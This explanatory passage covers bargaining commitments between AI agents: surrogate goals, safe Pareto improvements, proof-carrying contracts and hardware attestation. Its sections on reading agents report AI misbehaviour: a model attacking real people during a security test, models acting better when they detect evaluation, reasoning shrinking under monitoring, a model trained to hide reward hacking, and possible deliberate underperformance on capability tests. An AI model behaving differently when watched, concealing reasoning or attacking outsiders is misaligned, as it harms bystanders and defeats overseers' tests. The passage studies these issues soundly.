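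The policy must also distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. Suppose the target owns a machine worth 10 that will soon fail without a spare part. The only supplier has committed to charge 4 for the part or scrap it, and scrapping it would cost the supplier 1. If the target buys the part, it gets 6 and the supplier gets 4. If it refuses, it gets 0 and the supplier loses 1. These are the same payoffs as in the extortion game, so a program that rejected every binding demand for 4 would also refuse this offer and lose the machine.

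One test is to ask what would have happened if the other party had never appeared. The target would have kept 10 without the extortionist, but would have had nothing without the supplier. This test is hard to apply when the parties disagree about the starting point, for example if both claim to own the same thing. Two agents that refuse all threats could then each regard the other's demand as extortion, much like Kokotajlo's two AGIs.

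### Waiting to learn more

An agent that waits can write a better policy, but the other side may commit in the meantime. As a compromise, the agent could make a commitment and withdraw it if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other side may exploit this. If the threatener knows that the target will drop its never-pay policy if it faces a binding threat, the threatener commits and collects 4.

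A waiting period before commitments become binding would give each side time to see the other's commitment. But if each must then confirm or withdraw without seeing the other's decision, they face the original game again, because each would like to confirm while the other withdraws.

### Disclosing a secret on conditions

An agent could instead hide what it values, so that a threatener would not know what to attack. But secrecy can cause conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* with an example of two countries disputing a territory. The first country does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

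Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. If the second country is strong, it wins a war 70% of the time and expects 60 from fighting. If it is weak, it wins 30% of the time and expects 20. The first country thinks the second has a one-in-four chance of being strong, so it offers 20. This gives the first country an average of 65, compared with 40 if it offered 60.

A strong second country rejects that offer and goes to war. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but suppose an attack on its weak point would then cost it 30. Even if the proof persuaded the first country to offer 70, the second would be left with 40, so it prefers to fight.

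DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals the secret only to a program committed to using it as agreed. If both countries submit the right programs, the second reveals its strength and the first leaves the weak point alone. They could then split the territory 70 to 30 in the strong country's favour, compared with the 60 and 20 they would have got from war. A country that submits some other program does not learn the secret and faces punishment.

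Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs in games without private information. A similar theorem holds for programs that can reveal private information to some programs and not others, and it covers every efficient outcome. In the extortion game, a target could use such a program to reveal what it values only to agents whose programs rule out threatening it.

Anyone who reads the program's code may also find the secret in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the secret separately, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on information that the other agent had refused to disclose. They wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough or able to make the necessary commitments. Agents from different developers might also be unable to verify each other's programs.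 Conditional disclosure does not help an agent whose values are already public.

### A harmless target

Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested that an owner give an agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that the owner does not care about. The hope is that threats will target this "honeypot" instead of anything the owner values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertising. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent would be just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business suffers no harm.

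In the extortion game, suppose the target's agent gives in to 80% of threats, and the threatener cannot predict which. The owner adds a surrogate goal, so that if the threatener burns 0.9 of its own money, the agent treats this as being as bad as losing the thing worth 10. The table lists the owner's payoff first.

| | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
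| **Agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat** | 0, −1 | 10, −0.9 |
| **Average if the agent pays 80% of the time** | 4.8, 3.00 | 6.8, 3.02 |

The threatener slightly prefers the surrogate threat because it loses less if the threat fails. The owner gains 2 on average because the agent's refusals no longer lead to any loss. The owner still pays most of the time, so it does worse than it would with a policy of never paying that every threatener reads. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike such a policy, does not harm the other player. The owner also does not need to judge who has the stronger bargaining position.

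The threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. The owner would like the agent to refuse surrogate threats more often, since refusing them is harmless. But if the agent gave in to 75% of surrogate threats and still gave in to 80% of ordinary ones, the threatener would average 3 from a surrogate threat, minus what it lost on those that failed. Even if burning money cost it nothing, it would do no better than with an ordinary threat. An agent with a surrogate goal therefore benefits when others can read its objective accurately.

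Another problem, which Baumann raised in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the threatener may have private information. Suppose it has found a way to carry out the ordinary threat for 0.5 instead of 1. It would then average 3.1 from ordinary threats and go back to making them. The owner could make the agent give in to 83% of surrogate threats, which would raise the threatener's average from those to about 3.17. But the owner would then pay more often, including to threateners without such information.

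Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were much older than today's. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better:

1. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat.
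2. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh context, without the original message, it responds to the rewritten version.

The model that makes the final decision gets no information that the threat was harmless, so nothing leads it to treat the threat less seriously. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) matched the responses slightly better but had more side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method.

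These results are promising for a first attempt, but they show only that a model can respond consistently. The experiment had no threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it did not test whether a surrogate goal would deflect real threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change to delegates' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it achieves this however the delegates would have played the original game. Players can agree to such a change without estimating how likely conflict is or agreeing on a fair division.

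In their example, two countries want the same desert and send delegates to decide what to do. Each delegate can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. A country without an army would be at the mercy of an armed rival, so both delegates raise armies. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead agree to forbid armies and tell their delegates to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. For example, each country could pay its delegate according to the original payoffs.

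| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Delegates' scores under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the countries' average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If the delegates are more aggressive, the countries gain more. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could cheat by raising an army.

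The argument assumes that delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that is given only the scores, but less reasonable for a person who knows that the "war" is harmless.

The countries might also become more aggressive once conflict does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that other parties will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing does not encourage higher demands. It therefore matters when an AI adopts a surrogate goal. If the AI adopts the goal before deciding how stubborn to be, it makes that decision while it still cares about the threats it may face. If its owner decides this before the AI adopts the goal, knowing that future threats will be harmless, the owner has a reason to make it more stubborn.

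In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over a successor's values. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these clash, they struggle for control without the device. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each prefers to use such a program.

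The group expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could make this impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is generally sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody was available to approve it.

Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since some improvements favour one side more than another. They would then have a new bargaining problem, although they could still fall back on the original game.

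### Promises that others can check afterwards

A threatener has to look inside an agent to confirm that it has a surrogate goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies promises that others can check just by observing what the players do, which makes the promises easier for courts to enforce or for players to back with their reputations.

The simplest such promise is to never take certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether any promise of this kind would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

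Another possibility is a token game. The players write choices on pieces of paper, reveal them together and then do whatever they agreed beforehand for that combination. In one example, two countries dispute a sea route and can each claim it by announcement or by sending a navy. The token game changes their average payoffs as follows:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
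| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends a navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second sends a navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the strategic choices are the same but no result is worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4. The new payoffs are averages, which the countries produce by holding lotteries over what they will actually do. If both choose "navy" on paper, for example, they share control or fight with equal probability. The improvement therefore reduces the expected losses from conflict but does not rule out war. Other lotteries include results in which both countries claim each other's waters as well as the disputed part. Neither would do that in the original game, because claiming only the disputed part is always better.

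A computer can quickly determine whether a token game of this kind would help. In a two-player game, the players first rule out any action that is always worse than another. If two or more different results that remain possible are Pareto-optimal, a token game cannot help. The extortion game has no such actions to rule out, and two of its results are Pareto-optimal: 6, 4 when the target pays and 10, 0 when the threatener does nothing. Any formula of the kind used above that keeps the target's 6 and 10 unchanged also keeps its 0 unchanged, so a threat that the threatener carried out would be as bad for the target as before. The surrogate goal avoids this limit because the agent records a loss while its owner keeps the full 10.

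If both players could prove what they would have done, they could replace the bad result with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that such an improvement exists whenever the players can rule out clearly inferior actions and still be left with a possible result that is not Pareto-optimal. In the extortion game, the players could agree to leave the property intact whenever a committed threatener met a target that refused. But a target that knew of this agreement before choosing its policy would always refuse. The players would therefore have to prove what they would have chosen without the agreement's influence, which would be hard.

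Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a way around this that uses an outside investor. The players first play a token version of the extortion game. If their choices would lead to destruction, they leave the property intact and pay the investor the 11 saved, 10 from the target and 1 from the threatener. Their payoffs remain 0 and −1, so their reasons for refusing or threatening do not change.

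The investor buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players share the price. An investor who thinks there is a 5% chance of destruction would pay up to 0.55, which gives each player about 0.28 whatever happens. The investor must have no influence over the players, because it profits when they clash. The players must not learn the price before they choose, since it might change what they expect of each other. Because the threatener collects its share even if it makes no threat, people would also have a reason to pose as extortionists.

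## Ways to read and bind an AI agent

Surrogate goals and conditional disclosure work only if one party can read another's program, and if the program it reads is the one that later acts. Today's AI agents meet one of these conditions much better than the other. Nobody can yet reliably read a language model's objective, but several methods can limit what an agent can do without anyone having to read it.

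An agent is also more than its model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model that plans, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold that supplies tools, memory and other services. The same model might refuse to pay more than $2.00 for a kilo of rice under one set of instructions and pay $2.80 under another, so somebody who has studied only the model doesn't know how the agent will bargain.

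### Published rules and open weights

A written rule is the easiest evidence to read. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Its guidance includes "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

If Claude always followed this rule, a trading partner could rely on tests. But a constitution states how the developer wants Claude to behave, and training has to produce that behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

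A principal's instructions are no better as evidence. The principal might publish one version and give the agent another, and the agent may not follow the version it gets. In Liu's negotiations, agents given a long prompt about protecting private information still leaked it in 35% of cases.

Asking the agent what it would do is also unreliable. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

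Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run a copy. A partner can then test the copy as often as it likes, with the prompts it expects to use. But the model may still deviate in ways the partner can't detect. The published weights also don't show whether the other side is running them or a retrained version.

### Tests that the model can recognise

A partner might test an agent by giving it a chance to break a promise. The result is useful only if the agent would behave the same way in a real deal.

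Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself spoil the test, because the model may behave the same way regardless. To find cases where suspicion mattered, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic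 said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one case. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, faced a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

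peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. But they show how misleading a recognisable test could be. An agent that takes the shortcut 7% of the time has a 48% chance of passing ten tests in a row. If it behaved in tests as it does at other times, with a rate of 34%, its chance of passing all ten would be below 2%.

An inspector can also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

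One reason is that models need to write less down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. Models have become better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

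### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model was concealing. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score models' answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

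*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

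The tool revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. AI investigators with the tool were also better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data. However, the tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods.

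Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, personally thinks auditors can usually find goals planted in a model if the model is aware of them. Planted goals are a favourable test because the researchers know there is something to find and can recognise the right answer. An ordinary agent may have no single hidden objective, only tendencies that vary by situation.

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access that a trading partner rarely has. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that even outside evaluators need deeper access to models' internals to deal with models that recognise a test without saying so. So for most closed models, a partner has to trust the developer's account of what the tools found.

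### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids the problem of reading the agent by checking its actions instead. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, but the two sides agree on these terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
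- It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model and prompt that both sides choose at signing.
- The agency receives 300 euros, held in escrow, once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Each tool comes with a model of what might happen when the agent uses it. Before a tool runs, the agent must supply a proof of a statement that the Airlock writes itself:

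```
for every situation that fits what the agent can see
and in which the terms now hold:
    the tool's model allows at least one result, and
    the terms hold in every result it allows
```

Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and tries to book a hotel that costs 1,050 plus a fee of up to 100. The total could reach 2,050, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. A hotel at 980 with the same possible fee would pass, because the total could not exceed 1,980.

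The model must allow at least one result. Without this requirement, an action the model did not cover would meet the terms automatically, because there would be no results that could violate them. The Airlock also uses this requirement to block the final payment until the trip is complete, since the payment tool's model allows no result before then.

Prices may change while a proof is being written and checked. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's regular control steps may pass before the action runs, and its proof has to cover every change the model allows in that time. If more steps pass than the agent stated, it needs a new proof.

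In an illustrated session, the agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. It cannot prove that the hotel meets the minimum rating, because nobody has rated it. It asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and still gets 5, because the Airlock recorded the first answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks this without having to detect the trick. The agent also fails to collect the 300 euros before the visa arrives.

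### What the guarantee leaves out

The evidence for the Airlock is mathematical. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the terms hold at every moment whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious, and includes a version of the framework in Lean, the proof-checking language. The travel session only illustrates the design with simplified proofs and does not measure how often a working agent could find the proofs it needs. An agent that can't prove that a harmless action is safe can't take it, so a contract may expire even though the job was possible.

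The parties no longer have to trust the agent or each other, but they must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools. If a booking service can charge a fee that its model leaves out, the family may overspend even if the proof is correct. The contract also accepts the chosen AI model's hotel ratings as true, so a hotel would qualify if flattering photographs misled the model.

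A contract can also have the wrong terms. The terms rule out certain results but do not make the agent share the user's aims. In the travel example, the formal goal requires a confirmed hotel on each of the three nights, but not the same hotel, so an agent could move the family every day and still collect its fee. It could also choose a partner hotel rated 7 over a better and cheaper one.

### Hardware that identifies a program

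The parties also need to know that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on. They can run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can then send outsiders a signed statement that identifies the program by its cryptographic fingerprint, a process called remote attestation.

The same method can identify a language model. *Conditional Recall* describes how users could check a model's fingerprint before sending it sensitive information, and cites a measured slowdown of no more than 7% on one generation of Nvidia chips. A partner can then confirm that the other side is running its published weights and not a retrained version, which publication alone doesn't show. The attestation should also cover the instructions, the harness and the scaffold, since changing any of them could change how the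 agent behaves.

Attestation works best for small programs. The proof-searching programs from the prisoner's dilemma, for example, could use it to show each other that they were running the code they had published. A partner might still be unable to predict a neural network that had been attested.

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's maker and the chip's security. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers demonstrated attacks that used a program's timing, its pattern of memory access, or the processor's speculative execution (running instructions before it is clear they are needed).

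### An agent that forgets what it saw

*Conditional Recall* also examines a commitment to forget something, which people cannot make. It addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to see information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it.

Suppose a chemical recipe has an even chance of working, and is worth 10 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't examine the recipe should pay at most 5. If the buyer's agent could examine it inside a protected program that deletes it unless the agent pays, the buyer could offer up to 10 for a recipe that works and refuse one that doesn't. The seller could show the recipe safely, because an agent that refused to pay would leave without it.

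Forgetting could also reduce the delay that Abreu and Gul describe. If one side has visibly committed to forget the other's refusals, the other can no longer use them to show that it is obstinate. Two agents could also compare their limits inside a protected program and delete the limits if they failed to agree.

The commitment to forget works only if others can see it. In the model, the other players see that a player has chosen to forget, and that player remembers the choice. A person cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and an ordinary program might have kept a copy, so the promise again depends on the hardware. The result may also reveal some information. If a rice seller with a minimum price of $1.60 learns only that a deal is possible, it still knows that the buyer would pay at least $1.60.

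### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met, without either party's cooperation.

A smart contract could improve on the house buyer's bet, which the seller could undo by paying the other bettor to cancel it. The contract would destroy the buyer's $5,000 if the house sold for more than $16,000, so there would be no other bettor for the seller to pay.

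But the program needs the price of the house, which is not on the blockchain. Whoever reports the price becomes a new third party that the seller might bribe. The buyer and seller could also record a sale at $16,000 and exchange another $1,000 in cash. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* distinguishes a smart contract, which binds what happens on a blockchain, from the Airlock, which also controls actions such as bookings and the release of documents.

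Mistakes in the code can be expensive. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took tens of millions of dollars. Investors recovered the money only because most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger.

### Chips that enforce rules

The devices above bind one agent in one set of dealings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to bind the owner of a large collection of AI chips, including a government. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that would monitor all data passing in and out. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

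The second processor could certify facts without revealing the details behind them. For example, a state could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without disclosing the model or how much power it used. This would help a state that wanted to show restraint but could not safely open its systems to a rival.

The processor could also enforce rules, such as stopping a training run when a model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, or allowing a model to run only on approved chips with certain safeguards. A rule based on test scores would be weak, because a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

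The owner of a chip might control its rules alone, or changing them might require the consent of several states. Others have no reason to trust a rule that the owner can cancel at will. If several states have to agree to any change, no single state can withdraw, but they can still correct a mistake together. The processor could also require an update about every three months and block the chip without one. That would keep the rules current, but whoever issues the updates could shut down chips by withholding them.

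These devices are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions may have to compromise on security. Every party would have to trust the enclosures and the supply chain that produced them.

### Replacing the agent after the inspection

An owner whose agent has passed an inspection may be tempted to change the agent afterward, much as a firm's owner might secretly renegotiate a manager's contract. Commitment devices differ in how they deal with this, and in what they allow if the commitment was a mistake.

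| | If the owner replaces or retrains the agent | If the commitment was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof-carrying contract** | The terms still hold, because the Airlock checks the new agent too | The terms apply until the contract ends |
| **Attested program** | The fingerprint changes, and a partner who checks again will notice | The owner can switch programs, but not unnoticed |
| **Enforced forgetting** | A program with a different fingerprint does not receive the secret | Nobody can recover the deleted copy, though its source may share it again |
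| **Smart contract** | The code applies to the new agent as well | The code runs as written unless it includes a way out |
| **Rule-enforcing chip** | The rule covers any model on that chip, but none on other chips | Whoever controls the rules can update them |

Attestation protects a partner only if it is recent. A partner who checks an agent on Monday and deals with it on Friday needs to check again on Friday, in case its program has changed. An agent can also change while its program stays the same, because it may store memories or read an email that redirects it. Its fingerprint would not reflect those changes unless the fingerprint also covered the memories and emails. The Airlock does not have this weakness, because it assumes nothing about the agent.

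Hardware can be replaced as well. Petrie and colleagues consider putting their devices into military drones, so that a state could prove what limits it had programmed into them. But it would be very difficult to ensure the state could not swap the chips during a conflict, when the limits would matter most.

A principal may also be able to get around an agent's limit by sending another agent. Suppose a house buyer's agent proves that it cannot pay more than $16,000. The seller might refuse and wait, expecting the buyer to return with a second agent that can pay $18,000. A second agent would not get the buyer out of Schelling's bet, because the buyer forfeits the money if the price exceeds $16,000, whoever negotiates the purchase. For an agent's limit to be as binding, it would have to cover every agent and account the buyer could use, and the seller would need some way to know that it did.
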